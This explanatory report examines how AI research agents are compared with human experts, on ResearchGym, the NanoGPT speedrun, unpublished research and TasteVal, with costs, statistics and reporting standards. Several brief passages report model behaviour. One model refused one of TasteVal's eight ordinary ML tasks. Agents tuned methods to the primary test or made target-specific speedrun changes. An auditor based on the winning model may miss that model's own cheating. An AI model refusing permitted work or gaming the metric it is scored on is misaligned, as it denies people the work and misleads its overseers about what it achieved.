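*ResearchGym* takes its human baseline from published research. It started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, narrowed them to 90 with the help of an AI model, and kept five chosen by hand. It removes the new method from each paper's code but keeps the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the new one was meant to beat. An agent then has up to 24 hours on one GPU to invent a better method.

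In *ResearchGym*, the human baseline is the score of the missing method. The agent's score is divided by it, so 1.0 means that the agent matched the paper. *ResearchGym* reports that putting each missing method back gave scores close to the published ones, which rules out a fault in the setup that would make the target impossible to reach. It calls the human score a "soft upper bound" because an agent can exceed it.

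An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the paper's own method for explaining predictions about time-series data. A headline could truthfully say that an AI had outdone researchers whose paper was honoured by a top conference, but it would leave out the other 14 runs, in which the agent did not beat the older methods.

This is a demanding baseline because the researchers were specialists who chose their own question and may have spent months on it. They also presumably published the idea that worked and left out those that didn't, so their score is the best of an unknown number of attempts.

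The design also helps the agent in some ways. A large part of research is choosing a question that has a good answer, and the agent receives one that experts have already answered. *ResearchGym* also ranks agents mainly on one primary test per paper, whereas the paper's method had to work on several. An agent can tune its method to the primary test and neglect the rest, and GPT-5's agent completed only 26.5% of them on average.

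### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs until its prediction error on unseen web text falls to a fixed level. They may change the model's design or the training program, but not the hardware or the target. Whoever beats the current best time sets a record and publishes the code, and the next person starts from it. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

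The public list gives the size of each improvement but not the labour it took. In July 2026, METR tried to reconstruct that labour. Two contributors recalled how long they had spent on six records.

| Record | Speedup | Hours recalled | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
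| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours of work behind every record from the code changes and discussions, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. For the six records in the table, the model's estimates totaled 37% less than the contributors' own. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which raises 10 hours to about 16. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

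The agreement between the interviews and the AI model is weaker support than it first appears, because METR used the interviews to correct the model. The two can also differ widely on single records. For record 46, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about 7. METR's error range for the correction is 1.07 to 2.62, which alone would put the cost of 1% anywhere between about $1,600 and $3,900.

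Several costs are missing from the estimate:

- **Background thinking.** One contributor put his general thinking and discussion at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the table.
- **Other people's research.** Three of the six records drew on published papers, and METR didn't count the time their authors spent. It estimates that an original improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1% as one borrowed from elsewhere.
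- **People who never set a record.** The list names 38 contributors but nobody who tried and failed.
- **Computing.** The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. This matters little, since it comes to less than a tenth of the labour cost per record.

All four omissions make human progress look cheaper than it was, which makes agents look worse. METR also assumes that each further 1% improvement costs the same. Its data roughly support this for training times between 1.5 and 3 minutes, but it doubts that the assumption would hold over a wider range.

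The agents' results depend heavily on this figure. At $2,500 per 1%, Claude Opus 4.8 has an expenditure horizon of $3,300, meaning that people do better on larger budgets. If 1% costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. For a $5,000 optimization job, the better choice would be a person under the $1,000 assumption and Opus 4.8 under the $10,000 one. The ranking of the models changes less with the figure, and METR relies on it more.

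The agents also passed an easier check than the people did. A record joins the public list only after review, so METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the agents' changes he would accept. He would have kept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, rejecting changes that only worked for this exact target. That reduces Opus 4.8's gain from about 1.5% to 0.9% and GPT-5.5's from about 1% to 0.5%.

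METR first started the agents from record 12 (November 2024), but Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and both it and Opus 4.8 could name later records when asked. METR set those runs aside and started again from record 78 (March 2026), where no model showed knowledge of later records. By then AI had written some of the records, including number 72, so the record history was no longer entirely human, and the easiest gains for an agent may already have been gone.

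### Unpublished research

Models can't have memorized unpublished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), described earlier, used this by giving agents the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, and the papers' own authors judged their output and rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

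The human baseline here is a finished piece of research and its authors' sense of what a good answer looks like. The authors can recognize a weak argument or a pointless experiment, which no automatic score detects. They also have a stake in their own approach and might undervalue a good answer that differs from it. A blind comparison of both papers by outside reviewers would be a useful check. The authors' verdict is hard to turn into a number, so it can't show how close the agents came or how many hours of human work they replaced.

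### Records compared with recruited trials

| | Historical record | Recruited trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Up to thousands of teams per contest, but a single result per paper | Usually a handful of people per task |
| Motivation | Strong near the top, unknown below | Depends largely on pay |
| Hours | Unknown, or recalled afterwards | Timed |
| Teamwork | Common, and people build on each other's work | Usually one person alone |
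| Hindsight | The agent may have newer tools and a question known to have an answer | People can have the same tools and question |
| Solutions in training data | Likely for old public work | Avoidable with private tasks |
| Selection of successes | Severe for papers and public records, milder for leaderboards | Avoidable if the evaluator reports every attempt |
| Cost | Almost nothing for the human side | High |

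Using historical records can save a lot of money. Paying three people $100 an hour to spend eight hours each on every one of the 75 Kaggle contests would cost $180,000. Kaggle's leaderboards are free, and they show what people achieve when they have weeks to work and care about winning, a level of effort no evaluator could afford to pay for.

Hindsight and memorized solutions favour the agent, while teamwork, long hours and the selection of successes favour the human competitors. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, and a larger leaderboard doesn't reduce any of them. A small trial could measure some of them. If ten engineers attempted an old contest in 24 hours with today's software and no access to past solutions, their leaderboard rankings would show how much newer tools and the short time limit affect performance. An evaluator could then correct the comparison on similar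 contests without hiring people for each one.

Leaderboards are best suited to supporting claims about ranking, such as that an agent's predictions would have won a medal in a particular contest, and to tracking progress between models. They can't show that an agent works faster than a person, because the entrants' hours are unknown, and they provide little evidence about research as a whole. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle supplies a clear problem and clean data, whereas real AI research often includes defining the problem and preparing the data.

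A published paper can support the claim that an agent matched a specific expert result, provided the evaluator also reports how many runs the agent took. The paper doesn't show how a typical researcher would have done in the same 24 hours.

The speedrun is the only one of these records with an estimated price for human work, so it can support a claim about cost. The safest claim is that in mid-2026 the best agents could find roughly the first 1% of improvement for less than a person would charge, and that people did better on large budgets. The budget at which people start to outperform agents is too uncertain to quote without its range.

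Judgements of unpublished work are the most direct evidence of whether agents can do research by themselves, but two projects is a very small sample. Failing both is good evidence that agents don't reliably succeed at such work, but an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both one time in four.

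## How well existing baselines are designed and reported

A recruited trial can avoid many problems of historical records, but only if the evaluators run it well, and readers can judge that only from what the evaluators publish. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models. Wei and colleagues conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure reliably how far models and people differ, although developers and researchers often claim "super-human" performance.

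### Common failings

Wei and colleagues surveyed research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which studies whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They used this research to write recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines, condensed the recommendations into a checklist, and applied the checklist to all 115 studies. A review like this has to rely largely on published descriptions, which don't always show whether a trial was badly run or just badly described.

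*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, repeats several of the review's criticisms. Baselines often include too few people, which makes the human score noisy. Some evaluators shorten the human version of a test to save money, so people and models no longer take the same test. Poor incentives can lower the human score. Some reports claim that a model is "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.

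ML research trials have the same sample size problem. PaperBench's human score is based on one finisher per paper, and AppSci-Bench tested two people per task.

Reporting is also weak in language research that relies on people to judge text. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked such papers from 2023 to 2025 against a list that included 20 core criteria for reproducible science. It found that they under-report important details and that their study designs vary widely. The review counted any mention of a detail as reporting it, so the real gaps are probably larger. Although the people in these studies judge text rather than attempt tasks, readers need much the same information about them as about the people in a baseline.

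### A reporting checklist, sorted by premise

STREAM has items on human baselines, each with a minimum requirement and further details for full credit. The table groups them by the six premises required to claim parity with researchers.

| Premise | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people were experts | Number of people, their fields, and their education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
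| They tried hard | – | How the evaluators motivated them, and any signs of poor motivation |
| They had enough time | The time limit | The time people actually spent on a typical question |
| They knew enough at the start | – | – |
| People and agent worked under comparable rules | The resources people could use, such as internet access | Any important differences between the human test and the AI test |
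| The human number compared is the right one | Summary statistics, such as the mean | A margin of error, and the reason for choosing those statistics |

The fourth row is empty because STREAM covers sets of questions, which measure knowledge. On an ML task, a baseliner may lose hours to unfamiliar code, so a version of STREAM for ML research should cover how well people knew the code, how long they had to prepare, which hours the evaluators counted, and which version of any AI assistant people used.

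Another STREAM item, on interpreting results, helps with the last premise by asking developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this before testing, publicly or with a credible third party. An evaluator who hasn't committed to a human score beforehand can choose between the mean and the best of three after seeing the results.

STREAM calls for all of these details in the report that makes the claim, even when another group ran the trial. This would help when papers repeat scores from other papers. For example, a reader who sees PaperBench's 41% described only as the score of "top ML PhDs" doesn't learn about the four-week window or the AI assistants.

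STREAM grades only how a trial is reported, so a biased trial can earn full credit if its evaluators describe it honestly. PaperBench's best-of-three rule favours people, but Starace and colleagues published enough detail for readers to estimate the size of the advantage. Readers could learn less from a better-designed trial that was reported in less detail.

Developers' own reports only partly follow the STREAM standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. The comparison suggests that developers could easily improve by copying one another's best practices. Three reports from one season are a small sample, and they predate the standard, so they can't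 show how developers responded to it.

### Official guidance

In July 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The Network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Human baselines help a reader tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The guide calls them "beneficial" when an evaluation compares AI with the alternatives and says they should be statistically robust, but it doesn't say how many people that takes or how to find them.

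The guide also excludes evaluations of agents, assessments of expert-level ability, and studies of how much AI helps people, though the Network says that many of the guide's practices apply to agents too. An evaluator who wants to compare an agent with ML researchers therefore has to look elsewhere for advice on the hardest parts.

Some of the advice is hard to follow with only a few tasks. The Network recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another, with 20% to 30% of the items in the final set. This is sensible for a thousand questions, but with eight research tasks it leaves about two for the final comparison, and a human baseline on two tasks is weak evidence about research in general. The Network offers the percentages as a rule of thumb and considers the number of items more important. It would be better to tune the agent on cheap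 practice tasks that no baseliner attempts and keep all eight research tasks for the comparison.

The guide builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft from January to March 2026. NIST says the draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

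### Do new research benchmarks test people?

Many new benchmarks of ML research, including FML-bench and ResearchGym, compare agents with existing code or published methods without recruiting human participants. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) gives models three hours to build an evaluation of other models, and compares the result with questions drawn at random from public sources. This baseline is a useful minimum, since an agent that can't beat random sampling has added nothing, but an agent that beats it could still be far worse than a professional evaluation designer.

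*Automating ML for Science* (2026) has no human baseline, which makes its results harder to interpret. It acknowledges that a baseline from human researchers would be the most direct reference. Its agents try to improve published methods on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published scores by 10.4% on average, but two of the benchmarks account for more than half of that average. The agent cut the error by 64.4% on PFDelta, an electricity grid benchmark, but gained only 0.3% on ProteinGym, a protein benchmark.

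Neither number is easy to interpret. The ProteinGym result could mean that the agent did badly or that the published method leaves little room for improvement. The PFDelta gain could be impressive, or it could be one that any specialist would find in an afternoon. If a few specialists had spent the same time on both benchmarks, their results would help show which explanations are right.

Two recent benchmarks, AppSci-Bench and TasteVal, have recruited baselines. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts attempt each task. Both benchmarks have fewer than ten tasks, which suggests why recruited baselines are rare. Adding a task to a benchmark of published methods takes little more than setup time, but adding one to a recruited trial means paying several more experts.

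### What a rigorous trial costs

The most common objection to better baselines is their cost. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on office-style documents, reports no controlled human baseline, even though it estimates that one would have cost a modest $4,950 before platform fees. The estimate assumes one person per task for 110 tasks, at three hours a task and $15 an hour.

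ML research costs far more because the work takes days and the people are expensive. Having three people attempt each of eight tasks, at 60 hours per attempt and $100 an hour, would cost $144,000 for the attempts alone. The table adds other expenses, using TasteVal's figures for writing tasks, preparation and processor time. It assumes ten hours of preparation per attempt (the midpoint of the 4 to 16 hours that Jaffe and Sherburn paid for), $3 per GPU-hour, and one hour of review for every ten hours of recordings.

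| Expense | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the tasks | 24 attempts × 60 hours × $100 | $144,000 |
| Preparation | 24 attempts × 10 hours × $100 | $24,000 |
| Writing the tasks | 8 tasks × 30 hours × $100 | $24,000 |
| Reviewing recordings | 144 hours × $100 | $14,400 |
| Processors | 24 attempts × 40 GPU-hours × $3 | $2,880 |
| Total | | $209,280 |

Bonuses, recruitment and replacing people who quit would add to the cost. Few university groups could spend this much on a single benchmark, but the sum is small for a large AI company. The $144,000 is about half a year's base salary for one of OpenAI's early-career researchers, so a company that says its model matches researchers can't plausibly claim to lack the money for a human baseline.

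What the money buys depends on how large a gap the evaluator needs to detect. If the agent's average is known almost exactly, because the evaluator can run it many times, the number of human attempts needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d².

Here d is the gap between the average human score and the agent's, and σ is the standard deviation of people's scores on the same task. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. If σ is 15 points, which is realistic on a 100-point scale, detecting a 10-point gap takes 18 attempts, and the work on the tasks costs $108,000. Detecting a 5-point gap takes 71 attempts and $426,000. The modest trial, with 24 attempts, can reliably detect gaps of about 9 points. If the agent also had only 24 runs, with the same spread, the detectable gap would grow to about 12 points, so extra agent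 runs are a cheap way to make a human baseline more useful.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact, because early false positives set bad precedents. Applying this threshold to baselines would raise the number of attempts needed to detect a 10-point gap from 18 to 30, which would cost $180,000.

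It is harder to show that an agent "matches" researchers than that it beats them by a wide margin, because the evaluator needs many attempts to show that any remaining gap is too small to matter. A trial with two people per task will often find no significant difference even when a large one exists.

### What a cheaper study can still claim

Evaluators with less money can test people on a sample of the tasks, as *APEX-Agents* did with a fifth of its own. This checked the time estimates and also uncovered minor problems with the prompt, scoring or task information in 10% of the tasks, which helped the evaluators correct the rest. In ML research, a faulty scoring script can waste a week of an agent's runs, so that check alone may be worth the money. But a fifth of eight tasks is one or two, so sampling saves money only on larger benchmarks.

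Another option is to spread the same people over more tasks. Assigning one person to each of 24 tasks costs the same in attempts as assigning three people to each of eight, and the average covers a wider range of research. But writing the extra 16 tasks would cost another $48,000, and with one person per task the evaluator can't tell whether a low score comes from a hard task or a weak baseliner.

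STREAM accepts that a human baseline is sometimes too expensive. It asks developers who leave one out to explain why, preferably with a rough cost, and to offer another point of comparison. Developers could ask a panel of experts to agree in advance on which scores would be concerning. For ML tasks, eight experts working two days each would cost about $12,800, but the experts would be guessing what people can do, and estimates of research time can be badly wrong. Comparing the model with a stronger one is cheaper still, but the developer of the strongest model can't do this. STREAM also warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks unremarkable beside the last one while ability keeps rising.

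Whatever design evaluators use, they can limit their claims to what it supports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template for reporting trials of AI assistance. It includes the people and task studied, the AI they could use, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison and the period, along with a statement that any wider conclusion needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the data.

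The template also works for baselines. AppSci-Bench could report that, on seven agent-building tasks, Opus 4.8 working alone averaged 0.54, while professionals using Opus 4.8 with a soft limit of four hours averaged 0.58 over 14 attempts, with a standard error of about 0.04 on the human average. Two people per task are enough to support that statement, but not "AI matches applied scientists", which omits the time limit, the tools and the margin of error. A small trial can also show whether a gap is very large. If people averaged 0.58 and an agent 0.10, 14 attempts would be plenty to show that the agent was well behind on those tasks.

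## TasteVal's claim that models pass the experts, checked

Jaffe and Sherburn report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beats human experts at designing ML experiments and learning from their results. The evaluators recruited people for the comparison and gave them almost the same working conditions as the models, whereas most claims of this kind rest on old records or on people tested under different conditions. They also tried to measure judgement separately from coding skill, which most benchmarks of ML research don't do.

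### How an attempt works

Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, and describe them only as a group. The tasks include choosing training text, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting which answers people prefer, and making models resist hostile prompts. Some involve images.

In each attempt, a "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, chooses experiments and describes them in words. A "Coder" writes the program for each experiment, runs it on one H100 and sends back a report with the validation score. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Researchers can read the data and the reports, but they can't see the Coder's programs or run their own.

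Two monitors, also based on Opus 4.8, keep the Researcher's and Coder's roles separate. One reads each proposal before the Coder does and rejects it if it dictates the code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other checks the Coder's reports for research advice and leaked test scores. Another assistant, the "Liaison", answers the Researcher's questions about the Coder's progress.

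Every attempt stops after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. The 24 experts made 24 attempts, with at least two on each task and an average of three. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours beforehand reading and writing a short literature review, with only a summary of the problem to work from. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each model made six attempts at each task.

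### The compute multiplier and the performance multiplier

The headline measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours ÷ model's GPU-hours, to reach the same score.

If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The multiplier measures good judgement by the compute it saves, since a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer GPU-hours to reach the same score.

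Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse. They count only the GPU-hours the better attempt took to reach that score, but all 40 for the worse attempt. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts matched its 40-hour result in about 7% of the time, or less than three GPU-hours.

This rule exaggerates small differences between a model's score and an expert's. Imagine an expert who reaches her final score after 25 hours and then spends 15 more without improving it. A model that reaches the same score at hour 25 and finishes slightly above her gets a multiplier of 40/25, or 1.6. If it finishes slightly below her, it gets 25/40, or about 0.6. Long stretches without improvement are common, at least among models. Only 43% of the attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, improved their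 chosen submission's test score after hour 30.

The performance multiplier does not depend on GPU-hours. It is the normalized score described earlier, so a model that finishes halfway between the naive submission and the best expert gets 0.5.

The table gives the results for selected models at their highest reasoning settings, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last three columns are averages per attempt.

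| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed | Rejected by the monitor | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 24 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 24 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
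| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) | 44 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its figures come from seven. Scoring all models and experts on those seven gives it a compute multiplier of 2.25, almost the same as in the table.

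Four models scored above the experts on both measures, but these results aren't independent because they share the same human baseline. If the experts did worse than usual, every model would look better. Opus 5.5 also ranked first of 20 models, and the top model in a large group is likely to have had some luck.

A lead of 14% in score corresponds to a lead of 130% in compute because progress slows as an attempt goes on. If scores grow as a power of GPU-hours, Opus 5.5's two multipliers imply an exponent of

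ln 1.14 / ln 2.30 ≈ 0.157,

so doubling the GPU-hours would raise a score by only 11.5%. This is a rough curve, since both multipliers are averages over very different tasks, but it shows how much the compute multiplier depends on getting the human scores right. If the experts' scores were 5% too low, Opus 5.5's true multiplier would be about 1.7. If they were 14% too low, it would be 1.

The choice of measure also affects how fast models seem to be improving. The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5. It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace. Reports that AI's research judgement doubles every three months therefore describe how quickly models reach a given score. The scores themselves have improved much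 more slowly.

### The experts and their effort

Jaffe and Sherburn chose experts whose research experience was directly related to their task, which avoids testing able people outside their field. The experts' recent employers included Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oxford University and Microsoft Research. The list doesn't include how many came from each, and a group with two people from OpenAI would be quite different from one with fifteen.

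The baseline is best understood as the work of good specialists. The experts earned an average of $119 an hour, less than OpenAI's early-career researchers, so most of them probably weren't senior staff at frontier laboratories. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that the experts may not represent the most experienced researchers, according to *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

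The experts seem to have tried hard. The median expert worked 67 hours. The best experts proposed about twice as many experiments as the leading models, and cancelled more of them partway through. All 24 human attempts included questions to the Liaison, with a median of 28. Only 69% of model attempts included any, and the median among those was 4.

The strongest experts were also more careful than the models about random variation. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant. The models still did well, perhaps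 because a clean validation score makes false improvements less harmful.

It seems unlikely that the experts ran out of time just before they would have overtaken the models, as would have happened in PaperBench if it had stopped at six hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers with every attempt cut off at various points, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 GPU-hours onwards. They also found no clear sign that a bigger GPU budget would let the experts pull ahead, although this is an extrapolation because nobody worked past 40 GPU-hours. Newer models are less prone to the early plateau that o1 showed in PaperBench. After hour 30, 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved, about half the share for Fable 5.1.

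### Learning to direct an AI programmer

Giving everyone the same Coder removes differences in programming skill, but the experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working, in which they described experiments to a programmer whose code they were not allowed to see. The monitor rejected 5.6 proposals per attempt from the best experts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.1 classify the rejected human proposals. It classified 75% as underspecified, 10% as incomplete descriptions submitted by accident, and only 9% as containing too much detail about the code.

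The experts got better with practice. Their rate of rejected proposals fell by 69% between the first 10 GPU-hours and the last 10. Jaffe and Sherburn don't treat the rejections as clear evidence that the experts underperformed, because a rejection uses no GPU-hours. That is fair for the rejections themselves, but an expert who is still learning what to specify will probably also submit proposals that pass the monitor and produce an experiment she didn't intend, and those do use GPU-hours.

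The effect of such waste depends on which end of the interval is closer to the truth. A multiplier of 2.30 means reaching the expert's final score in about 17 GPU-hours instead of 40. If each expert had lost five GPU-hours to misunderstandings, she could have reached the same score in 35, and the multiplier would fall to about 2.0. The experts would have had to waste more than half their budget to erase the lead. At the lower end of the interval, 1.15, five wasted hours would be enough to erase it. A practice task before the real one would have removed most of this doubt, for perhaps a day's pay per expert.

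Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the split between Researcher and Coder also held back the models. They had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, writing and running its own code. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with the Coder, so the split made no measurable difference. They report no such test for people, who may have lost more. Many researchers form their ideas by plotting the data and running small programs on it, which the experts could do only by asking the Coder. The experts asked the Liaison many questions, which suggests that they missed being able to see the work.

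The models could think for any length of time between experiments, and so could the experts, up to a limit of 120 hours. But a model's thinking costs a few dollars, while a person's takes days. The ban on AI help also put the experts at a disadvantage compared with their ordinary jobs, where they could have asked a model to criticize a plan. The ban is right for measuring human judgement on its own, but it means TasteVal provides no evidence on whether Opus 5.5 alone beats an expert who uses Opus 5.5.

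The Coder and both monitors are Anthropic models, as are three of the four models that scored above the experts. Anthropic models might phrase their proposals in ways that other Anthropic models interpret correctly. This effect is probably small, because the monitor rejected about as few proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as from the Anthropic models, and Astra also scored above the experts.

Cheating doesn't seem to explain the models' lead. After each attempt, an auditor based on Opus 5.5 searched the records for submissions that broke the rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked everything it flagged by hand. It flagged none of the final submissions from the top four models. But the auditor could have missed some cheating, because TasteVal doesn't describe a similar check of the submissions it passed, and an auditor built on the winning model may overlook the same things that model does.

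### The best expert against an average attempt

TasteVal's choice of which scores to compare favours the experts more than any of its other rules. On each task, the human baseline is the best of about three attempts, while a model's result is the average of six. If TasteVal's experts varied as much as the people in AppSci-Bench did, the best of three would score about 22% higher than the average expert. Opus 5.5 would then lead the average expert by nearly 40%, compared with its 14% lead over the best of three.

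Three attempts are still very few for a claim about the best researchers. With the same spread, the best of ten experts would be expected to score about 15% higher than the best of three, which would eliminate Opus 5.5's lead. An evaluator who used ten experts would also have to give the model more tries.

Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt on average, including the GPU, against $9,123 for an expert. Both used about $100 of GPU time, at Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour. Most of the human cost is wages, nearly $8,000 for 67 hours at $119 an hour. This comparison still favors the experts, because nobody knew in advance which of them would do best. Getting the best of three attempts means paying for all three, about $27,000 per task. The same money would buy 97 attempts by Opus 5.5.

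In METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, people did better than agents on large budgets. But on the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert for less money. METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents are equally good value, therefore can't be calculated from the budgets they tried. The models' cost advantage is far larger than any plausible error in it and is TasteVal's firmest result.

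### Where the uncertainty lies

The 2.30 comes from measuring Opus 5.5 against Opus 5.0 and converting the result into human units. A direct comparison with the experts can't separate very strong models, because a model that finishes well above every expert gets credit only for how quickly it passed them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0) is closest to it in release date.

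The conversion relies on intermediate models that can be compared with both the experts and Opus 5.0. If an intermediate model has a multiplier of 0.8 against the experts and 0.5 against Opus 5.0, then Opus 5.0 is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, times as efficient as the experts. A newer model with a multiplier of 1.4 against Opus 5.0 then has a multiplier of 1.4 × 1.6, or 2.24, against the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn average the ratio over several intermediate models, separately for each task.

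This is reasonable, but it assumes that Opus 5.0's advantage over the experts is the same at low scores as at high ones. If Opus 5.0 gets decent results quickly but excellent ones more slowly, a ratio estimated from weaker models will exaggerate how far strong models are ahead of people. The ratio between references also varies up to ninefold from task to task. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured every model directly against the experts instead, the doubling time hardly changed, which supports the trend more than the 2.30 figure.

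The performance multiplier needs no conversion, so its value of 1.14 is better evidence that Opus 5.5 has caught up with the experts, even though it looks less impressive. Its interval starts at 1.01, so correcting for even a small bias against the experts could remove the lead.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate their intervals by resampling the tasks, and the model's attempts within each task, 1,000 times. They don't resample the experts, so the best human score on each task stays fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn also report large variation in human performance, so a different group of two or three specialists could easily have scored higher or lower.

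Resampling the tasks accounts for part of this. Different people attempted different tasks, so if the recruits on one task happened to do badly, the models look unusually strong on that task and the interval widens. Resampling doesn't correct for anything all the experts had in common, such as inexperience with the Coder or the absence of senior frontier staff. With only seven or eight tasks, the intervals are also rough. Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and a tenfold lead on one task out of seven raises the overall figure by 39%. Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, and this evidence supports that view.

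### Research without a visible score

TasteVal's tasks suit models partly because every experiment ends with a reliable measure of whether the idea worked, usually within ten minutes of scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that frontier research seldom offers this and that researchers usually have to build their own imperfect measure of progress. On a METR checklist of 16 factors that make work messy, they gave TasteVal's tasks an average of 7.5, against about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But they say the factors missing from TasteVal are among the most important in frontier research.

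TasteVal uses "messy" versions of four tasks to test how much the visible score matters. The instructions mentioned a hidden score but didn't explain how it worked, and the model got no validation data or scores. In almost every attempt, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly.

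| Model | Visible score | Hidden score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% |

Hiding the score roughly halved the compute multiplier, although with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Nobody tested Opus 5.5 with the score hidden, but if its multiplier of 2.30 fell by the same proportion as Opus 5.0's, it would be about 1.1, roughly level with the experts.

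No person attempted the messy versions either. The 0.54 compares a model that couldn't see its score with experts who could, so it understates how the model would do against people who couldn't see theirs, and Jaffe and Sherburn call it a lower bound for this reason. The size of the understatement depends on how much people would lose without a visible score. Experienced researchers are used to building their own measures, and the strongest experts in TasteVal were already more careful about noise than the models were, so people might lose less than half. But models can set up a test from public data in minutes. Having two new experts attempt each of the four tasks would cost about $73,000 at the price of the original attempts, and would show whether the models' lead depends on a visible score.

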